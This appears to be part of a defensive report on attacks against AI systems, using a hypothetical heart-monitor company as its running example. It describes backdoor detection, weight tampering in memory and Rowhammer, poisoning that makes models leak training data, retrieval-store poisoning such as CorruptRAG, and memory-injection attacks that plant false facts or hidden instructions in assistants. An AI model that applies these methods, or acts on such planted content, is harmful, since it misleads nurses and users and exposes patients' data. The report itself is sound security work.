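Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model give one particular answer. If adding the same faint blip to almost any dangerous trace makes the model classify it as normal, that blip is probably a trigger. Most reconstruction tools assume that the trigger has a fixed form and position. They work less well when the trigger varies with the input or is a meaningful feature, such as a particular phrase in a patient's notes.

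Other tools inspect the model itself. One trains a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones. It can work on models that process images, speech, text or tables, but the developer first has to train thousands of example models, which few medical device companies could afford.

NIST found that researchers had designed most defences for one family of image classifiers and for fixed triggers. These defences may not work well on the company's heart traces, and they would be even less useful for the part of its system that reads notes and drafts warnings.

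NIST also cites a theoretical result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, a heart model should respond strongly to some small shapes in a trace because they are signs of disease. A scanner cannot distinguish these shapes from ones an attacker invented by examining the weights alone.

False alarms are a smaller problem for the company than for a model's publisher. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 500. A company choosing between several suitable models can pick one that the scanner did not flag. The greater danger is that it would then trust that model too much, because the 90% detection rate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner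 had been tested on.

If the company finds a backdoor, it can try to remove it by deleting suspect parts of the network or by training the model further. Fine-tuning the model for the company's own purposes might also help by accident. But researchers have designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers, which is a common way to adapt a downloaded model because it takes little compute.

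Attackers who control the training software are even harder to catch. One attack in NIST's review makes the model worse at chosen categories by manipulating only the random choices the software makes during training, without touching the data. NIST calls protection against supply-chain model poisoning "a critical open problem".

More practically, the company could run a second model from an unrelated publisher on the same traces and send a nurse the cases where the two disagree. No one would need to guess what the trigger looks like, and an attacker would need to put the same trigger in both models. However, this roughly doubles the computing required and doesn't help if both publishers started from the same poisoned model.

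### Changing the weights in a computer's memory

Checks on a model's file do not detect changes made once the model is running. To run a model, a server copies the weights from disk into memory, and anyone with enough control over the server can change that copy.

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking hardware and firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), published research on this. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the research as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the underlying report, which calls the difference between the verified file and the running model "an integrity gap".

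The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes the two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

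Many parts of a server can access the memory that holds a model. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Firmware is another target. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes flaws in the controller that administrators use to manage certain NVIDIA servers remotely. A backdoor there could give an attacker control of all the software on the server, along with models, training data and results. Restarting the model would restore clean weights from the disk, but compromised firmware could change them again.

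Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the problem, although 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. More importantly, the attacker first needs privileged access to the server, and somebody with that access could already do great harm, for example by stealing the patients' traces. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this kind of attack. The demonstrations add evidence that an intruder can change a model's advice on one subject while the model file still passes every check.

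Other research shows that an attacker may not need that access at the start. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to touch. Gururaj Saileshwar, Chris Lin and Joyce Qu made this work on the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models (University of Toronto, *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*). In their paper, *GPUHammer* (2025), they used it to damage the weights of neural networks. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports that one changed bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

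Changing one bit can have a large effect because some bits control a number's size. In the common 32-bit format, some bits hold the number's digits and others hold its exponent, which sets its size. If a weight is 0.5, changing the last digit bit alters it by less than a ten-millionth. Changing the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is so large that the other values in the calculation barely affect the result.

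A heart model that became useless overnight would be dangerous, but the company would probably notice quickly. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice, which uses Rowhammer to plant a backdoor while the model is running. According to the paper, the bits that change differ from one memory chip to another, so an attacker cannot easily design one backdoor that works on every machine.

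Attackers can also use Rowhammer to take over the whole server. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that two teams independently did this by changing bits in GPU memory. That could give an attacker the kind of access that Eclypsium's demonstrations required. The attacks worked only with the IOMMU switched off. This protection limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and it is off by default in the settings Schneier describes.

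Switching it on is an obvious defence. Error-correcting memory also helps by storing extra bits to repair many small errors, though this reduces speed or capacity. Servers can also encrypt a running model's memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says one such arrangement should prevent the cloud host's administrators from seeing the weights, but does not cover physical attacks, flaws in the software that runs the model, or a malicious software image from the model's supplier.

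The heart-monitor company rents its servers, so it can't inspect the firmware. It can ask the cloud host whether the host verifies firmware, uses error-correcting memory and has the IOMMU switched on. It can also feed the live model a few traces with known answers every hour, which would reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a backdoor. If it adds the fixed rule for long pauses between beats, it should run that rule on the monitor or on a different server, because an intruder who can change the model's weights can probably also change a rule stored on the same server.

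## How poisoning can make a model leak personal data

Poisoning is an attack on integrity, but it can also cause a loss of confidentiality. An attacker who adds records to a training set, or corrupts the model that training starts from, may be able to make the finished model reveal other people's records. This is the most direct way poisoning can lead to a personal data breach, because it gives personal data to someone who isn't authorised to have it.

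In other areas of computer security, being able to write data to a system has let attackers read private data from it. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) mention a flaw in old web browsers that let attackers read a person's emails by sending them a crafted one. They asked whether an attacker who can write to a training set could likewise use that ability to read from it.

### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

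A model memorises a record when it keeps details of it as well as the general pattern. A model trained on heart traces should learn what an irregular rhythm looks like. If it is clearly more confident about one patient's trace than it would have been without training on it, it has memorised something about that trace. Researchers measure this by training some models with the record and others without it, then comparing their confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that models may need some memorisation to reach their best accuracy. Unusual records tend to affect a model most, so a patient with a rare rhythm is normally more exposed than one with a typical heartbeat.

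In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or something close to it, studies how the model responds to it to work out whether the record was in the training data. Learning that can still reveal a secret, because everyone in the heart-monitor company's training set had some reason to wear a heart monitor.

Extraction means recovering the record itself. Researchers usually report the share of training records that a model reproduces, either exactly or almost word for word. For a short secret such as a phone number, they can rank every possible value by how likely the model finds it and see how high the true one comes. Exposure expresses this in bits:

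exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit code has a million possible values. Its exposure is about 20 bits if the true code ranks first, and zero if it ranks last.

### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical membership attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, even though attack A exposes some people completely and attack B reveals almost nothing about anyone.

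They therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack identifies when its false-alarm rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) is very low, such as 0.1%. They tested a simple attack that looks for records on which the model makes small errors. Its average accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time.

Suppose a thief has stolen heart traces from 10,000 people at clinics, and 100 of those people were in the company's training set. An attack that identifies half of the people in the training set, with a 24% false-alarm rate, would flag those 50 and 2,376 others, so nearly all the flags would be wrong. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would flag the same 50 and only about 10 others.

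Carlini and colleagues also built a stronger attack. It trains comparison models with and without the record, then checks which group the target model resembles. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard it as the best attack for someone who sees only a model's outputs and needs a very low false-alarm rate.

### Poisoned records that expose other people's

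Tramèr and colleagues combined that attack with poisoning. They trained image classifiers on about 25,000 small photographs each, and added mislabelled copies of 250 target images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 59% of the targets that were in the training data when each target had eight poisoned copies, up from 7% without poisoning. The models' accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%, even with all 250 images targeted at once.

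Wrongly labelled copies lower the model's confidence in the correct label, so the presence of the original makes a visible difference. Correctly labelled copies would not have helped the attacker, because the model would then be confident about the image whether or not the original was there. Without poisoning, the models labelled one photograph of a ship correctly with at least 99.98% confidence, with or without the original in the training data. With 16 poisoned copies, their confidence in the correct label was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was in the training data, and at most 2.4% if it was not.

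Poisoning did the most harm to records that had been safe. For the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four poisoned copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. The company therefore can't promise patients that having a typical trace will keep them from being identified.

Poisoning also made training data easier to extract. When the researchers hid a six-digit number in a language model's training text, adding 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find it from 9,018 to 230. That raised the number's exposure from about 7 bits to 12.

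In most of these tests, the attacker had to know the target record, at least roughly. Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no specific target but supplied half the training data, as one of two hospitals might in a joint project. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised the share of the other party's records that the attacker detected from 9% to 16%. Encrypting the joint computation would not prevent this, because the malicious hospital follows the protocol but contributes bad data.

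*TabPATE* (2026) reports a similar effect on small tables that a model reads as examples in its prompt. Twenty mislabelled copies raised the attack's average AUC (the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member) from 0.73 to 0.96. Averages can mislead, however. On a blood transfusion dataset, ten copies raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, but the share of members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 1.1% to zero. With 20 copies, that share rose to 15%.

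### Corrupted base models

A company that carefully controls its training data may be able to keep poisoned records out. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers have therefore turned to poisoning the model the company downloads.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of base models to create "data traps". During fine-tuning, a trap stores one training example in the model's weights and then shuts, so that later training does not overwrite it. They recovered dozens of examples from image and text models, including recognisable pictures and nearly exact copies of sentences.

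Their attack has demanding assumptions. The victim must fine-tune all of the model's weights, and the attacker usually needs a copy of the finished weights. When the researchers could only query the model, they could tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data, but they recovered whole images only from a simple network. The traps also reduced the model's accuracy, though a malicious publisher could compensate by releasing a larger model.

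In a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen and colleagues made membership inference more precise using queries alone. The fine-tuning survey reports that their poisoning also exposed similar records the attacker had not targeted.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that the publisher of an open language model could extract other companies' fine-tuning data in bulk. They put a hidden extraction function into four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, as a customer would. By querying the fine-tuned models, they recovered up to 76.3% of the users' questions and instructions word for word. This rose to 94.9% when they knew the opening words of each one. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on general tests, and further fine-tuning tended to increase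 the leakage because the models learned the new data more thoroughly.

The attack relies on a setting that trains the model to predict the user's input as well as the response. Several common fine-tuning tools enable this setting by default. In a medical system, the input, such as a patient's question or a clinic's note, may be the most sensitive part.

A later study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), casts doubt on how reliable this attack is. It tested the attack on eight combinations of model and dataset. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the attack increased near-verbatim extraction in four and reduced it in the other four, and the rate never exceeded 4.52%. Unlike the earlier study, this one used mathematics and coding problems, trained for three passes through the data instead of five, and probably made fewer queries, so its results don't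 refute the earlier ones. Still, a company should not assume that a malicious publisher could always recover three-quarters of its data.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how malicious code shipped with a model can also make it memorise secrets while a company fine-tunes it on its own machines. An attacker can later recover those secrets by querying the model.

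### Leaks from clean base models

Furukawa and Oprea also found an attack that works even when the publisher is honest. Their attacker was one contributor to a crowdsourced dataset, knew only its general subject, and saw only the text the finished model generated. In the strongest result, the attacker could recover 8.84% of other contributors' questions almost word for word after adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, up from 2.38% without poisoning. The best filter they tested caught only 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of what it flagged was clean. Training the model only on responses reduced leakage, but poisoning still increased it in most tests.

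Those questions contained no personal data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) targeted identity, card and phone numbers. The attacker knew the layout of a form but not the secret written in it. The poisoned data made the model assign low probability to similar but wrong numbers, which pushed it to memorise the true number when it trained on the victim's form.

The attack was tested in federated learning with ten participants, one of them malicious. The attacker targeted 100 secrets held by the others. Depending on the language model, 83% to 100% of the secrets were memorised well enough that the model gave each a probability above 50%. Without the attack, the figure was at most 7%. In a similar test, models that read both images and text leaked secrets from medical forms. However, the attacker needed 100 poisoned samples for each secret, and the server used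 plain averaging with no defence against unusual updates.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, offers some protection against ordinary leakage. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack detected 82.6% of the training records after full fine-tuning, but only 1.5% after LoRA. Poisoning may remove this protection. The Llama models that Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA leaked none of the target secrets before poisoning and nearly all of them afterwards.

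### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the model, whoever supplied it, whereas most defences check for signs of a known attack. The usual method caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise, so the same data could produce many different models.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give the formal definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

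P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 1, the record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7, ignoring δ.

This also limits membership inference, because the attacker concluding that the record was there is one of the possible outcomes. Ignoring δ, an attack can catch a share of members at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that is at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and 5.5% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so it sets no limit.

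Some developers still choose differential privacy budgets (epsilon) above 8 because they expect real attacks to leak much less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe when the base model is untrusted, because their corrupted models leaked nearly as much as the theory allows.

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, since the same cap applies to poisoned records as to any others. But the cap applies to each record separately, so an attacker with k poisoned records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). Ma and colleagues express this limit using a score that measures how far the model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. If the score is never negative and δ is 0, k poisoned records can reduce it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The table uses an ε of 0.1.

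| Poisoned records | Most the attacker can divide the cost by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 148 |
| 90 | 8,103 |

The guarantee is strong against one bad record but offers almost no protection against 90, which is roughly the most a backdoor needed in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. Actual protection may be better, because the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried fell short of the theoretical maximum.

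The privacy guarantee for an honest patient's record holds in any dataset, including a poisoned one, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. But it weakens if the patient has several records. The heart-monitor company has an average of five traces per device, so an ε of 1 per trace allows a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, for a typical patient. The company should set its limit per patient.

The main drawback of differential privacy is lost accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used it, extraction almost stopped, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. They had only 5,000 training examples. A company with 200,000 traces could probably add noise with less loss of accuracy, but its model might get worse at recognising rare rhythms, which it has to learn from a few patients.

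Al Mamun and colleagues say they can bypass differential privacy by measuring the model's errors on many candidate secrets, but their results don't support this for any useful privacy guarantee. The true secret ranked first only when the noise was so low that ε was infinite, meaning there was no guarantee. When ε was 10, the secret was only in the top 100. They also tested just one secret in one small model.

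### What an attacker would need against the heart-monitor company

An attacker would first need to corrupt the downloaded model or get poisoned records into the training set, for example through the labelling contractor or hijacked monitors. The company would then have to fine-tune the model on patients' readings, which it already does. Finally, the attacker would need a copy of the fine-tuned weights or a way to query the model. For membership inference, the attacker would also need a trace to check against the model.

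The last step is the easiest for the company to block. Its model runs on rented servers and sends warnings to nurses, so the publisher of the base model has no ordinary way to query it. The company should keep it that way by restricting access to the weights, limiting queries per account, and hiding confidence scores. *TabPATE* reports that, in tests without poisoning, an attack that saw only the model's labels caught an average of 1.4% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, barely better than guessing.

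Checking a downloaded model file is also worthwhile. Wen and colleagues recommend in *Privacy Backdoors* that publishers release fingerprints of their model files and that users insist on them. Fingerprints would not, however, reveal a model that its own publisher had corrupted.

The part of the system that drafts warnings needs extra care if the company ever fine-tunes it on patients' notes, because a model that writes text can repeat what it memorised. The company should first remove names and phone numbers from the notes, then train the model only on the responses. Removing those details is the more reliable measure, because the model can't leak a phone number it never received.

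Restricting access would stop working if the company sold the model to hospitals or installed it on the monitors, because outsiders could then copy the weights or query the model without limit. Before doing either, the company should retrain the model with differential privacy, using a low ε per patient, and check that it still recognises rare rhythms. If the retrained model fails that check, the company should keep the model on its own servers.

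## Tampering with the data a running system relies on

An attacker can make an AI system give wrong answers without touching the model. Suppose someone edits a patient's notes to say that the long pauses between her heartbeats are an old and harmless condition. The AI system monitoring her heart may then draft no warning, even though its training data was clean and its weights are unchanged.

Data tampering can happen anywhere in the pipeline, but this section covers tampering after training. A false note in the data the system uses affects only the answers that draw on it, whereas a poisoned model can misjudge any patient until the company retrains or replaces it. Correcting the note fixes later answers, but a nurse may already have acted on an earlier one.

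Researchers often call both kinds of attack "poisoning". *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, uses "knowledge poisoning" for malicious content that someone puts into a document store or memory before the system retrieves it. Several attacks described below therefore have "poison" in their names but leave the model unchanged.

### Altered CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of tampering with medical images, using software that adds lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans or removes them. A neural network redraws a small part of the scan to match the tissue around it.

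Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the software had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had tumours added, and judged 94% of those whose scans had tumours removed to be healthy. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with tumours added to their scans and 87% of those with tumours removed. In the first trial, an AI screening model that had won a $1 million competition misclassified all 30 scans with added tumours as cancerous.

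When the researchers used a cruder method, pasting in tumours from other patients' scans, one of the radiologists spotted all ten fakes but also called three genuine scans fake.

Mirsky and colleagues also showed that an attacker could gain access to the scans. In a security test at a working hospital, they secretly connected a device to a CT scanner, then intercepted and altered scans crossing the internal network. The hospital did not encrypt that traffic. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said that encrypting such traffic was "not common practice".

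The experiment included only three radiologists, though they agreed closely with one another. It suggests that human review is weak protection when the reviewer sees the same false data as the model. For example, a nurse who checks a heart-monitor warning against the altered trace will probably agree with the model.

### False documents in a retrieval store

Retrieval software usually converts each document and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A false document therefore has to resemble the question closely enough to be selected, and then lead the model to use its false content in the answer.

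Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out and tested those two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for systems that read documents before answering. They added five false texts per target question to a store of about 2.7 million texts. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, although the simulated attacker could neither read the store nor query the model.

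Allowing five false texts per question favors the attacker, because they can make up everything the system retrieves if it reads only five documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one text per question. In that text, the attacker writes that sources giving the correct answer are outdated.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared a version of CorruptRAG with a passage that simply stated the wrong answer, using 921 general-knowledge questions and four system designs with the same language model. For each design, the table counts only the questions it had answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the false passage.

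| Design | CorruptRAG passage succeeds | Plain false passage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ten passages once, then answers | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Decides for itself what to search for and when to stop | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, and the copies debate | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Works through about 2,600 passages piece by piece | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The design of the system clearly matters a lot, but it is less clear why the last one did best. There, the false passage was competing with thousands of genuine ones instead of nine, and Korn could not separate that effect from better reasoning. The debating design would be a poor choice anyway, since his version gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

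The plain passage can also reasonably represent an honest mistake, such as an out-of-date note. In the simplest design, the passage misled the system about half the time.

An attack's success also depends on the model. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested an attack that uses a single passage of at most 100 words, which names the correct answer and gives reasons to dismiss it. They compared it with four earlier attacks on eight models. No attack was the strongest against every model, and each of the five defences they tried let some attacks through.

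The success of a false document probably depends less on the size of the store than on how many genuine documents compete with it by addressing the same question. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand, but the original attack worked in a store of millions.

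A system with a small document store can retrieve the same document for most prompts. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a test in which a single false rule made up 1.6% of the store. The system retrieved it for about 85% of prompts, though a system does not necessarily follow every rule it retrieves.

The heart-monitor company's store is large, but the system looks up one patient at a time. If one of a patient's 12 notes is false, that note competes with only 11 others, however many patients the company has. The model also did not learn in training whether this patient has a pacemaker. Some of the defences that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested would therefore not help, because they compare retrieved text with what the model learned in that training. Private records may be easier to falsify convincingly than the general knowledge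 in these experiments.

### False memories

Many AI assistants save facts about their users and reuse them in later conversations. Memory poisoning makes an assistant save something false, which can affect conversations weeks later. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant reads, and the effect usually ends with the conversation.

The subject got wider attention in November 2026, when *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported a warning from the security company Forcepoint. In the source of that warning, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes an assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake travel helpline, saves it as a fact, and recommends the helpline a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. This is an illustration with a short simulation, so it doesn't show how often such attacks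 work.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants false records in an assistant's memory just by asking it questions. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and more than 70% of attacks achieved the attacker's aim.

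Those results assumed a nearly empty memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an assistant that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all staff, to try to make it fetch a different patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to under 7%. With a small Llama model, it fell from 53% to zero.

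This is reassuring for a busy hospital, but the test involved only one pair of patients and two small models. The result also suggests that new patients are the most exposed, because the memory holds no genuine data about them yet.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied a different route, in which the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the user asks the assistant to read. They tested six leading models from spring 2026 and measured each step separately:

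- **Saving.** When the models managed their own memory, they saved false preferences or beliefs in 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of attempts.
- **Retrieving.** In later conversations on a related topic, the system retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time. On unrelated topics, it did so 3% to 18% of the time.
- **Acting.** When the assistant was carrying out a related task and had the false memory in front of it, it acted on the memory in 60% to 89% of cases.

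For related topics, the whole chain succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests that aimed to change what the assistant said, and in 3% to 66% of those that aimed to change what it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved memories meant to change what it did. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each.

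A defence can look much better than it is if nobody tests it against an attacker who knows about it. One set of rewritten instructions cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false preferences or beliefs to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one interaction can be enough for an attack, and that its attack left answers on other subjects unaffected, so general testing would be unlikely to reveal it.

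Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants, mostly for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, including some health businesses, in 60 days of email traffic. The companies placed the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. How often the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time.

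Faizan proposes storing each memory with its source and a note of whether the user confirmed it. Software would then hold back memories that contradict older ones or contain instructions for future behaviour. TechRadar objects that this makes an attack harder, but the assistant will still treat any false memory that gets through as true. Giving each user a separate memory also has limits, because an attacker may be able to pose as another user. If the heart-monitor company ever adds a memory to its system, it would do better to keep medical facts out of that memory and look them up in the notes each time.

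### Customer records and logs

Someone can mislead a system by changing its records, without planting a persuasive document or a hidden instruction. For example, a lender's model may refuse a loan because someone changed one figure, the customer's income. The model uses the new figure like any other, and a reviewer would see nothing odd about it.

Intruders target logs because logs show what happened. An intruder who edits a patient's note may also delete the log entry for that edit. The company would then struggle to find the damage.

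### How hashes, signatures, logs and provenance work

SHA-256, a common hashing method, gives a file of any size a 64-character fingerprint called a cryptographic hash. The company computes and stores the hash when a heart trace arrives, then later computes it again and compares the two. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match means the trace has not changed.

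But an intruder who can edit both the trace and the stored hash can alter the trace and replace the hash to match. A digital signature prevents this. The signer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered trace. NSA and its partner agencies advise signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision.

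Signatures do not reveal when an intruder deletes a trace or replaces a corrected note with an older version that also has a valid signature. An append-only log addresses this because users can add entries but not change them. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later entry, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor.

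A log that nobody can edit may conflict with a patient's right to have data erased. The company should therefore log hashes of the traces and keep the traces themselves where it can delete them. Even the hashes may count as personal data as long as the company can link them to a patient.

A provenance record adds the data's history. For a trace, it would include the monitor, its software version, the time, the reviewer who labelled it and any program that processed it. If a hash check shows that one trace has changed, the provenance record helps the company find other traces handled by the same devices, people or software.

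The same controls work for model files. The publisher signs the weights, and the company checks the signature on download and the hash each time it loads the model. The provenance record should list the base model and dataset version used to produce each update.

### Two false traces in the heart-monitor pipeline

On 3 March, a monitor sends a trace with a four-second pause. The company hashes and signs it on arrival and adds the hash to its log. On 10 April, an intruder replaces the pause with normal beats. On 1 May, before fine-tuning, software recomputes the hash, which does not match the one in the log. The company stops the run, restores the trace from a backup, and looks for other records that the same account changed.

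Also on 3 March, a hijacked monitor in another home sends a normal-looking trace while the patient's heart is pausing. The company hashes, signs and logs the false trace, which passes every later check because it has not changed since it arrived. Having the monitor sign its own readings would not help if the attacker controls the monitor and its key. If the company later learns of the hijacking, it can at least use the provenance record to identify which traces came from that monitor.

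Mirsky and colleagues recommend that CT scanners sign every scan. Signatures would expose their attack, which altered the images after the scanner had made them. The standard file format for medical images supports signatures, but in 2019 they had not seen a hospital system use them.

Most attacks on retrieval stores and memories resemble the second trace. The attacker adds a new document instead of changing an old one, or gets the assistant to write the false memory itself, so the hash is correct from the start. The company can still require a clinic's signature on every note, which would keep out strangers but not somebody using a stolen clinic login.

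To guard against false data that arrives through the proper route, the company needs a second source or a limit on what one record can do. For example, it could let patient notes make the system more cautious but never cancel a warning by themselves. The nurse would then see the warning alongside the note, its author and its date. This would produce some unnecessary warnings for patients whose pauses really are harmless.

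### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA and its partner agencies released joint guidance on AI data security on 22 May 2025 (NSA, 2025). It is non-binding advice, mainly for government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure that use AI.

The guidance covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, which includes datasets and models from other organisations; maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning and deliberate misinformation; and data drift. It also recommends ten general practices, which the table compares with the attacks described so far.

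| Practice | What it would help stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Data from unknown sources; further use of data from a source known to be bad | False data from a trusted source |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Later edits to traces, notes and model files | Data that was false on arrival; new false documents |
| 3. Sign trusted revisions | Edits by anyone without a valid key | Edits by someone who holds a key or has stolen one |
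| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Intruders moving between systems; some changes to data or weights in memory | Poisoned data that enters through the normal route |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Outsiders, and staff who have no need to edit labels or notes | A bribed reviewer who is allowed to edit labels |
| 6. Encrypt data | Interception and alteration of scans on a hospital network; theft of backups | False data that someone entered before encryption |
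| 7. Store data securely | Theft of data or keys from storage devices | Edits through the live system |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Membership inference and extraction; with differential privacy, the influence of a few poisoned records | False notes and memories; federated learning also gives attackers a route to the model |
| 9. Delete data securely | Recovery of patients' data from discarded disks | Any form of poisoning or tampering |
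| 10. Keep assessing risks | Nothing directly, but it can reveal which other practices are missing | Attacks that nobody thought to assess |

Of the ten practices, the first three protect most against tampering. None reliably detects a false record from a trusted source, although the guidance elsewhere suggests cross-checking facts before training.

NSA and its partners also recommend adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, published later that year, larger amounts of clean data did not weaken the backdoor. Their guidance says that abrupt changes in performance are more likely to come from an attack and gradual ones from drift. That is a reasonable first guess, but a false note about one patient would hardly change the system's overall performance.

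If a database fails its certificate check before training, the guidance is to abort the run and audit the whole database. The heart-monitor company can delay a training run, but it cannot stop monitoring 40,000 patients because one note fails a check. Its live system should ignore that note, keep analysing the patient's readings, and alert the nurse that part of the record is unreliable.

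## When an attack on an AI system is a reportable personal data breach

A company that finds a false note or a poisoned dataset has to repair it. It may also have to tell the data protection authority within three days, but only if the attack caused a personal data breach. Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines this as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. A stolen database clearly fits this definition, but a poisoned model is harder to classify because it can harm patients whose records nobody touched.

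### Security, effect and personal data

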